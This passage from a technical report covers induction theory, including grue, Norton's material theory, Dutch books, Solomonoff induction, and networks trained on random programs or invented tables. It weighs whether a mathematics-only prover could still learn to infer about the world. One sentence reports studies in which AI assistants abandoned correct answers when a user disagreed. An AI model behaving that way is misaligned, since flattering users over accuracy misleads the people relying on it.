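Carnap's prior favours constant labelings, which assumes that we know which labelings are constant. Nelson Goodman showed that this is a real assumption. Suppose the objects are three emeralds, labeled 1 if green and 0 if blue, and people examine the first two before some date and the third after it. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and examined before that date, or blue and not examined before that date. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped.

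| Labeling | In ordinary terms | In Goodman's terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 111 | green, green, green | grue, grue, bleen |
| 110 | green, green, blue | grue, grue, grue |

If Carnap's rule starts from grue and bleen, 110 and 001 get probability 1/4 each and the other six sequences get 1/12 each. After two green emeralds, the probability that the third is green is then (1/12)/(1/12 + 1/4) = 1/4, compared with 3/4 when the rule starts from ordinary colours.

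Grue's definition mentions a date, but that doesn't make grue more artificial than green, because someone who grew up with grue and bleen would need a date to define green. A formal library gives no reason to prefer either pair of labels, because renaming turns any proof about one pair into a proof about the other. But a neural network may well learn "the same symbol again" more easily than "the same symbol until the third place, then the other one". In that case, the preference for green over grue would come from the network and the way people encode its data, not from any theorem.

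### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, concludes that no universal form of inference makes inductions good, which he sums up as "All induction is local." He compares two arguments of the same form, "Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all of them do" and "Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all of them do." The first is safe because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties (sulfur, which has several forms with different melting points, is an exception). The second is not safe, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. In both cases, the strength of the inference depends on a fact of chemistry.

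On this view, a prover that knows no chemistry has no grounds for any conclusion about bismuth, no matter how many theorems about inference it has proved. Norton thinks this applies to Bayesian reasoning too. To work out how far one white swan supports the hypothesis that all swans are white, a person has to know how probable a white swan would be if the hypothesis were false, and that probability depends on facts about swans.

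Chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform. On Norton's view, that induction must have relied on earlier facts, which were learned from still earlier ones, and so on. Norton accepts this difficulty in the epilogue of *The Material Theory of Induction*, calling it "something like a regress".

More importantly for a prover, Norton's examples count against rules that turn data alone into conclusions, and Bayes' theorem isn't such a rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Samir Okasha, who points out that the result of Bayesian updating also depends on the prior. A universal rule can therefore have blanks for local facts. Norton says that the Bayesian system is so general because it gives very little until someone specifies the probabilities. That is some reassurance that a prover that learns the rule knows little about the world. But the prover could still reuse the rule, because a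 rule with blanks applies equally well to bismuth, weather and people.

### What coherence fixes

There are well-known arguments that degrees of belief ought to follow the rules of probability. In a Dutch book argument, a person whose beliefs break the rules accepts a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone who has seen the labels 1 and 1 gives probability 3/4 to the third label being 1 and 1/2 to its being 0. They would pay 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the label is 1, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is 0. They would spend $1.25 and get back $1 whichever label comes up.

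David Lewis extended the argument to learning. Suppose someone has Carnap's prior but plans to forecast 1/2 after seeing 1 and 1, instead of 3/4. A bookmaker who knows about this plan can proceed as follows:

1. Before any labels appear, sell the person a ticket for $9. It pays $12 if all three labels are 1, and refunds the $9 if the first two are not both 1.
2. Sell them a second ticket for $1, which pays $3 if the first two labels are both 1.
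3. If the first two labels are both 1, buy back the first ticket for $6.

All three prices are fair by the person's own beliefs at the time. If the first two labels are both 1, the person loses $3 on the first ticket and gains $2 on the second. Otherwise they get the refund and lose the price of the second ticket. They are $1 poorer either way.

The physicist Richard Cox reached a similar conclusion in 1946 without using bets. He assumed that plausibility is a number, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. Together with consistency and some technical conditions, these assumptions imply that plausibilities follow the rules of probability, apart from a possible change of scale.

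These arguments fix how a person's beliefs must fit together. Anyone who gives probability 1/3 to the first two labels being ones and 1/4 to all three being ones must, after seeing two ones, give probability 3/4 to the third being a one. But the arguments don't determine which prior to use. Equal weights, Carnap's prior and the grue prior are all coherent, and after two ones they give probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4 that the third label is a one.

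Norton points out that even coherence depends on some facts when the argument for it uses bets. There must be rules for turning beliefs into bets, some way to place the bets, and a person who wants to avoid a guaranteed loss. A belief about the big bang does not seem to meet these conditions.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald address how learning theory can prove that some algorithms are better than others if the no-free-lunch theorem is true. They answer that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model. The model contains the assumptions, so it is a mistake to look for their justification in the algorithm.

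Empirical risk minimization, for example, takes a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate rules and picks the one with the fewest errors on the sample. If the examples are independent draws from one source, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 examples, this bound is 3.4 percentage points for ten candidates and 8.3 for a million. (It applies to the average, whereas Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier, bounds the chance of a large error in one sample.) An algorithm that picks the candidate with the *most* errors approaches the worst candidate at the same rate. So, relative to a given class, picking the candidate with the fewest errors is provably better than picking the one with the most.

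This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because the guarantee is only relative to the best candidate rule. If all the labels are random, the guarantee still holds but is useless, because even the best of ten rules is wrong about half the time on new cases.

Adding candidates until one of them must be right doesn't help either. A million objects have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible labelings. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains them all, the bound with 1,000 examples is about 19, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The relevant measure of a class's size is its VC dimension, the largest number of objects that it can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for the two constant labelings and 3 for all eight labelings of three objects. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that classes with infinite VC dimension are not learnable, and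 that the no-free-lunch theorem is part of the proof. Any class small enough to learn from therefore leaves out some possible labelings.

The guarantee also assumes independent draws from one source. This is a version of Hume's principle, since it requires future cases to come from the same source as past ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say one can relax this assumption to allow sources whose statistics don't change over time, but not much further. As with the telephone poll, no theorem can establish that a real source meets the condition.

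### Meta-induction

Schurz's reply to Hume avoids that assumption. His forecaster records how well various methods have predicted and averages their current forecasts, giving more weight to the successful methods. Schurz calls this meta-induction because it is induction about methods rather than events.

Suppose one method always predicts that the last outcome will repeat, another always predicts that it will change, and each loses half its weight whenever it is wrong. On a strictly alternating sequence, which the encoder in the last section failed on, the first method has 1/1024 of the second's weight after ten rounds, so the combined forecast is almost perfect.

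With a milder penalty tuned to the number of rounds $n$, the average error with $m$ methods exceeds the best method's by at most $\sqrt{\ln m/(2n)}$. The error is the distance between the forecast probability and the outcome. This is the same expression as for empirical risk minimization, but here it holds for every possible sequence, even one that an adversary chooses. Schurz concludes that meta-induction is a good policy whatever the world is like. Since ordinary induction has the best record so far, following meta-induction then means using it.

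Meta-induction still needs a list of methods, and if they are all bad it will be bad too. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) similarly argues that the no-free-lunch problem also applies to any procedure for judging whether a framework is adequate. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to avoid assumptions altogether, but it doesn't affect the inequality, which holds for any finite list of methods.

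This result should worry the designers of an ignorant prover more than any other in this debate. It is a pure theorem, it makes no assumption about where the data come from, and its procedure can be written as a short working program. A prover that learned to carry out the procedure, and not only to prove the bound, could apply it to any stream of outcomes for which it had a few rival predictors.

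### What Bayesian updating presupposes

In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) asks where hypotheses get their meaning, a question that comes before the choice of prior. Updating on an event $E$ changes the probability of an event $A$ from $P(A)$ to $P(A \cap E)/P(E)$. Both events belong to a collection that is there from the start. The formula doesn't add events to the collection (the weather observer never arrives at snow) or connect them to anything. Wu accepts that a larger system might invent new hypotheses, and claims only that the updating rule doesn't explain how it would do so.

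Wu also shows that correct probabilities don't guarantee that a system will use them. In the example, two systems have to return a bit unchanged if a hidden setting is 0 and flipped if it is 1. One example reveals the setting, and both systems update their probability for it correctly. But they classify new bits with a separate memory cell, which starts at 0. The first system copies the setting into the cell and the second never does. Their reported probabilities are identical, yet the first is always right and the second is right only half the time. If a tester writes the correct setting into both cells, both systems are always right.

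In the weather test, good forecasts from a retrained prover would not show that it could act on them. If the testers supply part of the solution, success doesn't show that the prover could have found that part itself.

Wu grants that small Transformers can closely match exact Bayesian forecasts in controlled tasks. Wu's main argument about language models is that a model that learns about events only from text has evidence of what people report, and people don't report things in proportion to how often they happen. Wu cites a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues, in which the colours that text-only models associated with objects matched the frequencies in text more closely than they matched people's judgments of the objects. Such a model could update perfectly and still be wrong about the world, unless it also had a good model of how people choose what to write.

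The paper also presents evidence about how models use what they have learned. Some models could answer a question about a fact in one direction but not in reverse, and some assistants gave up correct answers when a user disagreed. Wu does not infer from this that the models lacked the information or had no beliefs. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they may not describe current models.

Wu also follows Hume in tracing the idea of causal necessity to a feeling, the pull we feel from one event to expecting the event that usually accompanies it. Wu leaves open whether language models have anything like this feeling. This part of the argument matters least for safety, because a system could predict and exploit causes without the feeling, and Wu agrees that models trained on text can supply useful causal knowledge.

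A prover trained on formal mathematics is a more extreme case than Wu's text-only model, because its training data contain no reports of events. Its bridge assumptions would have to come from somewhere else.

### The bias of a trained network

Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that their separation of method from model works less well for neural networks. A trained network that reads a string of weather records and forecasts the next letter takes only data as input, so it must have some bias and do well in some towns and badly in others. Even if its training included no facts about the world, it would still have biases from its architecture and from the mathematics it was trained on, whether or not they suited the world.

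The assumptions a network learns from formal training might suit the world quite well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues against the no-free-lunch theorems that the world is full of structure, and that a learner that prefers simple explanations can exploit this structure without knowing in advance what kind it is. If formal training gave a network such a preference, the network would contain no facts about the world, but it would have a reasonable default for the inputs that Bayes' theorem leaves unspecified. Jiang and colleagues found gains from training on sorting and brackets before text. This shows that abstract data can better prepare a network for real data, but it doesn't show whether a preference for simplicity was the cause.

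## Solomonoff induction and networks trained on random programs

Bayes' theorem requires a prior but doesn't specify one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every computer program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry out the full method, but since 2024 several groups have trained neural networks on the outputs of random programs to approximate it. These networks had no world knowledge, so they are good evidence on whether a system can learn to make inferences without it.

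### Program length as a measure of complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print it. (A universal computer, or universal Turing machine, can run any program, as an ordinary computer could with unlimited memory.) A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A million fair coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

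Solomonoff imagined feeding fair coin flips to a universal machine $U$ as its program. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits then comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and the probability that the output begins with a string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, where $p$ includes only the bits the machine has read by the time it finishes printing $x$. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

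Suppose only three programs print strings that begin with 11:

| Length | Output | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 bits | 111111... | 1/8 |
| 5 bits | 110110... | 1/32 |
| 6 bits | 110000... | 1/64 |

After the bits 11, the probability of another 1 is 8/11, or about 0.73. If the next bit is 0 instead, the first program is ruled out and the second has two thirds of the remaining weight. This is ordinary Bayesian updating in which each likelihood is 0 or 1. Programs that keep reading coin flips while they run can also model random sources, such as Degenne's weather.

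The hypothesis class is therefore enormous. It includes programs that print records containing a code for snow, a possibility the weather observer could never arrive at, and programs that simulate people making choices.

### The convergence bound

Let $\mu$ be the true source of a binary sequence, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for it. If $\mu$ is computable, Solomonoff's forecasts approach the true probabilities:

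$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, add up the errors for both symbols, which doubles each side. The proof is short:

1. The program for $\mu$ is one of those in the mixture, so $M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every string $x$.
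2. Taking logarithms, a code based on $M$ is at most $K(\mu)$ bits longer than a code based on $\mu$, however long the data.
3. The expected extra length is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two forecasts at each step. In natural-logarithm units this sum is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least twice the squared error, and dividing by two gives the bound.

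If the shortest program for the town's weather has 100 bits, the squared errors add up to at most about 35. The forecast can then be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most 3,466 days on average, even if the record lasts for a million years. A forecaster who already knows that each day depends only on the day before could count transitions and would usually get within 0.1 of both probabilities in about three hundred days. The bound is a worst case, but the comparison gives some idea of how much longer learning can take when a forecaster assumes so little.

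If the source isn't random and the shortest program that produces its sequence has $N$ bits, someone who always picks the more probable bit makes at most $N$ mistakes. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, and the true program's weight of $2^{-N}$ is never eliminated. Grau-Moya and colleagues correctly conclude that the predictions are perfect after at most $N$ mistakes, but nobody can tell which mistake is the last. A program that prints a billion ones and then only zeros is short, so a mistake can come after a billion correct predictions.

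Proof assistants already contain part of this theory. Elliot Catt and Michael Norrish formalized Kolmogorov complexity in HOL4 in 2021, and in 2022 Yannick Forster, Fabian Kunze and Nils Lauermann published a Coq proof that no program can compute it. The convergence bound needs little more than a weighted sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Pinsker's inequality, so a current prover could probably prove it in Lean. The Lean definition of $M$ would be noncomputable, like Mathlib's posterior.

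### Why no computer can run it

Computing $M(x)$ exactly requires knowing which programs ever print $x$. A program that has run for a year without printing anything may be in an endless loop or may be about to print something, and Alan Turing proved that no method can decide this for every program. Running more programs for longer gives lower bounds that get closer to $M(x)$, but never shows how far off they are.

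Putnam's argument about prediction programs shows that no program can compute Solomonoff's forecasts. If one could, another program could use it to print, at each step, whichever bit had the lower forecast probability. The resulting sequence would have finite complexity, so the squared errors of the forecasts would have a finite sum. But each error would be at least 1/2, so the sum would also have to be infinite, which is a contradiction.

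A related limit is that provers can show that an explanation of some data works, but usually can't show that it is the simplest. A 100-bit program that prints a string proves that the string's complexity is at most 100 bits. But Gregory Chaitin showed that for any sound formal theory there is some number $L$ such that the theory can't prove of any specific string that its complexity exceeds $L$. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity above a billion bits, and print that string, which would then have a short program after all.

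### Which machine, and what it already contains

Program length depends on the machine. If machine $V$ can run programs for machine $U$ after reading a 1,000-bit interpreter, complexities on $V$ are at most 1,000 bits higher, which adds at most 347 to the bound on squared errors. That addition is negligible for an endless sequence but not for a short one. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, note that the choice of machine matters little in the limit but may be vital in practice. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite a stronger result, that a suitable machine can produce any distribution on sequences of a given finite length. For example, on a machine with a built-in instruction for "grue", the grue hypothesis would be the simple one. Solomonoff's prior therefore needs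 an assumption too, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires.

Ebtekar and colleagues ask which programs are short for someone with access to certain information, rather than which are simple in an absolute sense. In their example, a person can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it out, giving a compressed file, giving a short command that downloads it or, to someone who has memorized the play, giving its name. They call the available information a vantage point and add it to the universal machine as a second input that every program can read. They then prove a limit on how much lower another predictor's total loss can be than that of Solomonoff induction from this vantage point. The limit is the amount of information about the data that the predictor's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a constant that depends only on the machine.

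This theorem suggests how much ignorance would hurt an ideal learner's predictions. Suppose the vantage point is Mathlib, and a rival forecaster knows that the probabilities in the town are 0.8 and 0.4. The rival's total lead, measured in bits of code length, is then at most roughly the few bits needed to specify those two numbers. A rival who knew all of meteorology could gain a much larger lead on real weather, but it would still be a fixed number of bits, however much data followed. More data could therefore make up for a prover's initial lack of world knowledge. Real provers have limited computing power, which the theorem ignores, so the result shows only that ignorance isn't a permanent barrier in principle.

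### Learning from a universal machine

Grau-Moya and colleagues were the first to train networks on the outputs of a universal machine. They generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions in which every string of instructions is a valid program. To keep the computation finite, they limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. They also made interesting programs 137 times more common by changing the sampling probabilities, and proved that such a change keeps the distribution universal under mild conditions.

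The network receives only a program's output and predicts each symbol from the earlier ones. Every training sequence comes from a newly drawn program, so memorizing one program's output doesn't help with the next. With unlimited capacity and data, the network that minimizes the loss makes the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture over programs. Training on many tasks in this way is called meta-learning, because it produces a network that can learn a new task from the data in its input without changing its weights.

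They tried five architectures, each in three sizes. Three of these were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal memory: a plain one and two with an added stack or tape. The others were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that retains information for longer, and Transformers. The largest Transformer had only six layers. The test data came from three sources:

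- Variable-order Markov sources, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of previous bits. A method called context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian forecast for them.
- Fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which need different kinds of memory.
- The universal machine itself.

On the Markov sources, the largest Transformers and LSTMs matched the exact Bayesian forecasts after training on sources of the same kind. This task is very close to the weather test at the start of this report. In Degenne's town, the probability of good weather depends on the previous day, and about one in eight of the random sources has this form, with its own pair of probabilities. For each context, context tree weighting uses Carnap's rule with $\lambda = 1$. So a small network can learn, from synthetic data alone, to forecast the weather in an unfamiliar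 town about as well as Bayes' theorem allows.

Training on the universal machine gave weaker results on other data. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested those networks on the algorithmic tasks and found a "small increase in accuracy" for the Transformers. LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources, after retraining on a universal machine with only two output symbols. However, the baseline was a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability, and a program that only counted symbols would often beat it. The paper's introduction is too generous in calling this successful transfer.

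On the universal machine's own output, all the networks did better than a reference score based on the length of the program that generated each sequence. But the reference is loose, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks approach Solomonoff's universality. The Transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while LSTMs did better. Young and Witbrock suggest that the cause may be how these Transformers represented positions, since their training included none beyond 256. If so, the failure is weak evidence about Transformers in general.

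### Random networks as a source of data

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaces the universal machine with LSTMs with random weights. A stream of random characters is useless for training because it contains nothing to predict. Passing it through a random LSTM introduces repetitions and other regularities, and passing the result through another random LSTM can introduce deeper ones. Bloem proves that enough rounds of this can approximate a universal machine running for any fixed number of steps, though the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of rounds.

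He trained Transformers of several widths on about 20 million such sequences of 512 characters. He tested them, with no further training, on six simple datasets and on a second group that he had also used to tune the settings. The data included artificial sequences, Wikipedia, a German book and computer code. Every model did better on every dataset than the 8 bits per character that a forecaster would score by giving all 256 possible characters the same probability.

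That is an easy standard, since most text uses far fewer than 256 characters. So Bloem also compared the models with Markov models tuned for each dataset, which predict the next character from up to five previous ones by counting what followed them earlier in the same 512 characters. The Transformers didn't beat the Markov models on most of the artificial datasets, but they did substantially better on the real data, where larger Transformers did better still.

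Oddly, the networks did relatively well on Wikipedia and worse on much simpler data. In one artificial dataset, every six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse, so half of all the bits are perfectly predictable. A universal predictor should learn this pattern quickly, but Bloem's models did not, and he concedes that "universal" slightly overstates what they achieve. The models probably learned heuristics that help with many kinds of data, such as predicting that characters frequent early in a sequence will stay frequent. This would help with Wikipedia but not with the reversed bits.

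Bloem also trained one model further on real data. It reached its best score on Wikipedia or on Linux code about a million sequences sooner than the same network did from random weights, though the final scores were similar. It also largely kept its ability to predict other kinds of data. He thinks networks learn general computational structure from such data, not primarily world knowledge. If he is right, removing facts about the world from a training set removes very little of what helps a network learn quickly.

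### The 2026 successors

Ebtekar and colleagues name two later projects. In one, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks from random weights, a generator and a learner. In each round, the generator writes programs for a universal machine, the learner trains to predict their outputs, and the generator gets a reward for outputs that help the learner.

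Choosing the reward was the hard part. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding outputs that the learner predicts badly, but mixing random bytes into an output makes it harder to predict without adding anything to learn. They therefore give a high reward to an output that would change the learner's weights in a direction similar to their overall change over the second half of training so far. Random bytes push the weights in no consistent direction, and an output that the learner already predicts well hardly changes them.

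Cowsik and colleagues tested the learners on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and mathematical sequences, without training on any of these. The loss fell as a power law in computing power, with exponents comparable to those for training directly on natural data. This means the learners improved at a similar rate, but not that they were equally good. Learners trained on random programs from a fixed distribution, as in Grau-Moya and colleagues' method, improved much more slowly. Cowsik and colleagues did use natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so a small amount of information about the world leaked into the training.

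*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), by Peter Shaw and colleagues, approaches simplicity through the training objective instead of the data. It builds on the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data. Shaw and colleagues prove that some objectives of this kind for Transformers have a minimum that compresses any dataset optimally, up to an additive constant, as the resource limits grow. They warn that ordinary training may have trouble finding that minimum.

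The most striking results came out this month. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, generated each training sequence with a new random system of a few dozen variables. Each variable changes over time by a random equation, some of them only every second, fourth or eighth step, and at each step eight of the variables determine one byte of output. After 150 billion bytes of this, a network with 300 million parameters read Wikipedia articles in six languages, with its weights fixed. Its loss began at 8 bits per byte and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language, after a million bytes, which is about the length of two novels. It also compressed other data better than two standard compression programs, gzip and PPMd (in bits per byte):

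| Data | gzip | PPMd | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | 2.40 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| Molecules | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Protein | 4.44 | 4.13 | 3.89 |
| DNA | 2.25 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
| Symbolic music | 3.93 | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Audio | 6.35 | 4.90 | 4.18 |

The figure for DNA is less impressive than it looks, because DNA has four letters and a code that treats them as equally likely uses only 2 bits per letter. The network also fell far short of Solomonoff induction, which would make only a limited number of mistakes on the binary digits of $\pi$ because a short program prints them. The network still used a full bit per digit after a million digits.

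Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random systems by how well the resulting network predicted natural language. That choice puts some information about language into the design, though the training data contains no natural language. More such information enters in *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026), where a language model repeatedly rewrites the program that generates the data, and Gu and colleagues keep the versions that best prepare a network for real text or code. Networks trained on the resulting data needed 9 to 33% fewer steps of later training to match networks first trained on hand-designed data. When designers select synthetic data for its usefulness on human text, that text influences the system they build.

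Ebtekar and colleagues warn that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, the random programs can't fully explain why these networks do well on real data. The architecture and the training method must explain part of it, and a prover would share both.

### Predicting a sequence and proving something about it

All these networks were trained to predict sequences from hidden sources, so they could lower the loss only by working out from the data what kind of source each sequence had. A prover's task gives it no reason to do this. The convergence bound holds for every computable source, so a prover can derive it by the four steps above without looking at any data. The proof checker accepts or rejects the proof, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the prover can forecast anything.

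Proofs also all follow the same rules of logic, just as Rule 110 is the same in every example. Each random program has its own rules, which the network has to infer. This difference could shrink if developers replaced all the names in a formal library with random strings, different in each file, to remove clues about people. The network would then have to work out what the symbols in each file mean. If the file states the definitions, the network can mostly look them up. If it doesn't, the task becomes much more like learning an unfamiliar language from a sample. Replacing names to keep out world knowledge could therefore give the prover more practice in inference.

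For some theorems, the difference almost disappears. Consider the statement "there is a program of at most 60 bits that prints these 1,000 bits within a million steps". Chaitin's limit doesn't apply, because the statement gives only an upper bound. The hard part of the proof is finding the program, as it was with the request for a short program that outputs recorded static, and that search is a form of induction. If the program keeps running, it also predicts the next bit. Developers could produce millions of such theorems by running random programs and recording what they print, and the prover would then train on much the same data as the networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues. A rule that excluded only facts about the world from the training set would allow all of these theorems.

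## Networks trained on invented datasets that predict real ones

The networks that learned from random programs are research prototypes, but a similar kind of network is already used to fill in missing entries in tables, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a company will go bankrupt. These networks can learn entirely from tables that a computer program made up. The best ones now predict missing entries in real tables more accurately than methods that analysts tune separately for each table. This is strong evidence that a network can learn to draw conclusions about the world without first learning facts about it.

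### Filling in hidden labels

Müller and his coauthors introduced the method and named the result a prior-data fitted network. As Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, describe it, the designers first write a program that invents datasets. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task from the prior, for example a random rule that links the columns of a table to a label.
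2. Use the task to generate rows with labels.
3. Hide some of the labels.
4. Have the network forecast the hidden labels from the rest of the dataset, and adjust its weights to make the true labels more probable.

Each round uses a new task, as in the training on random programs, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. A user then supplies a real table with some labels missing, and the network returns probabilities for them.

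Suppose each invented dataset has only three labels, and the program follows Carnap's prior, which gives 111 a probability of 1/4 and 110 a probability of 1/12. Out of 1,200 datasets, about 300 will be 111 and 100 will be 110. If the program always hides the third label, the network receives "1, 1" about 400 times, and the hidden label is 1 in about 300 of these cases. If the network forecasts a 1 with probability $q$, its average loss in these cases is

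$$-\tfrac34\log_2 q-\tfrac14\log_2(1-q)$$

The average loss is 1 bit for a forecast of 1/2, 0.944 bits for 0.9, and 0.811 bits for 3/4, which is the minimum. Training therefore pushes the network towards 3/4, the forecast that Bayes' theorem gives, without anyone having to calculate that number or include it in the training data.

### Why the loss teaches Bayesian prediction

The same argument works for any prior. Let $D$ be the labeled rows, $x$ a row without its label, and $y$ the hidden label. The Bayesian forecast, called the posterior predictive distribution, averages the forecasts of all tasks $t$, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

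$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D)\,dt$$

The network, with weights $\theta$, gives its own forecast $q_\theta(y\mid x,D)$. Training minimizes the expected value of $-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)$ over invented datasets, which we can write as $\ell(\theta)$. The derivation has four steps:

1. Group the invented datasets by what the network receives, $x$ and $D$. Within a group, the hidden label has the distribution $p(y\mid x,D)$, by the definition of conditional probability.
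2. The average loss within a group is therefore $-\sum_y p(y\mid x,D)\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)$, the cross-entropy between the two forecasts.
3. Cross-entropy is the entropy of $p$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q_\theta$.
4. Averaging over all groups gives

$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[H(p(\cdot\mid x,D))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\big]$$

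The first term depends only on the prior, so training can't change it. In the example, it contributes 0.811 bits after two ones, and forecasting 1/2 adds 0.189 bits of divergence. The loss reaches its minimum only when the network's forecasts match the Bayesian ones.

This result is useful because the designers need only a program that produces examples, whereas the usual approximations to Bayesian inference need a formula for the probability of the data under each hypothesis. The designers can therefore use priors for which nobody could work out a posterior.

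But the divergence is an average over the prior, so a large error on a rare kind of dataset adds little to the loss. On datasets that the program never produces, the network's forecasts don't affect the loss at all, just as Mathlib's posterior can take any value after a report of snow that the model ruled out. The derivation also doesn't guarantee that training finds the minimum.

### From smooth curves to real tables

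Müller and colleagues first tested the method on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over curves for which a formula gives the exact Bayesian forecast. After two points on a curve, the network's predictions and margins of error were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match remained close for datasets of up to 2,000 examples and improved with more training. When the smoothness and scale of the curves were also unknown, there was no exact formula, but the network came closer to the Bayesian forecast than two standard approximations did. It was over 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

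They used a Transformer that ignores the order of the rows, which builds in the symmetry that de Finetti's theorem assumes. The weather in Degenne's town lacks this symmetry, so a user would have to add a column with the previous day's weather to forecast it.

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in 2023, applied the method to classification in small tables. Its successors can handle much larger ones:

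| Version | Year | Rows | Columns | Parameters for classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

*Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that on tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN v2 did better in five seconds than any earlier method with four hours of tuning. A separate group developed TabICL, which needs less computation because it first compresses each row. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which has about 28 million parameters and was trained on about 35 million invented datasets. Training took the equivalent of 24.5 days on one H100 graphics processor, which is little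 by the standards of language models.

The usual test is TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten comparisons out of eleven. Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3.5*, report the following ratings:

| Method | Elo | Median training time per 1,000 rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 seconds |
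| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 0.7 seconds |
| RealMLP | 1474 | 2,951 seconds |
| LightGBM | 1404 | 417 seconds |
| CatBoost | 1394 | 1,346 seconds |
| XGBoost | 1352 | 693 seconds |

The last four methods learn each table from scratch, and their figures are for tuned versions combined into ensembles. RealMLP is a neural network, and the other three use decision trees. TabPFN-3.5's lead of 392 points over RealMLP corresponds to winning about nine comparisons out of ten. These figures come from Prior Labs, which sells access to the model, but the benchmark is public and the margin is much larger than the reported uncertainty.

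One of the datasets is used to predict which Polish companies will go bankrupt. Jäger and colleagues report that TabPFN-3.5 almost solves this task, with a score above 0.997. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random company that went bankrupt above a random one that didn't. The network does this without any concept of a company, by finding the pattern in the numbers of the labeled examples it receives.

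The results are weaker where the labeled rows and the new rows come from different sources. BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, includes tables that require predictions for a new hospital or country, or for a later period. Tuned neural networks still have the highest ratings on such tables and on very large ones, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on tables with up to 100,000 rows. When the sources differ, the assumption that all rows are drawn independently from one source fails, and training on invented data doesn't remove the need for that assumption.

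### Does real data help?

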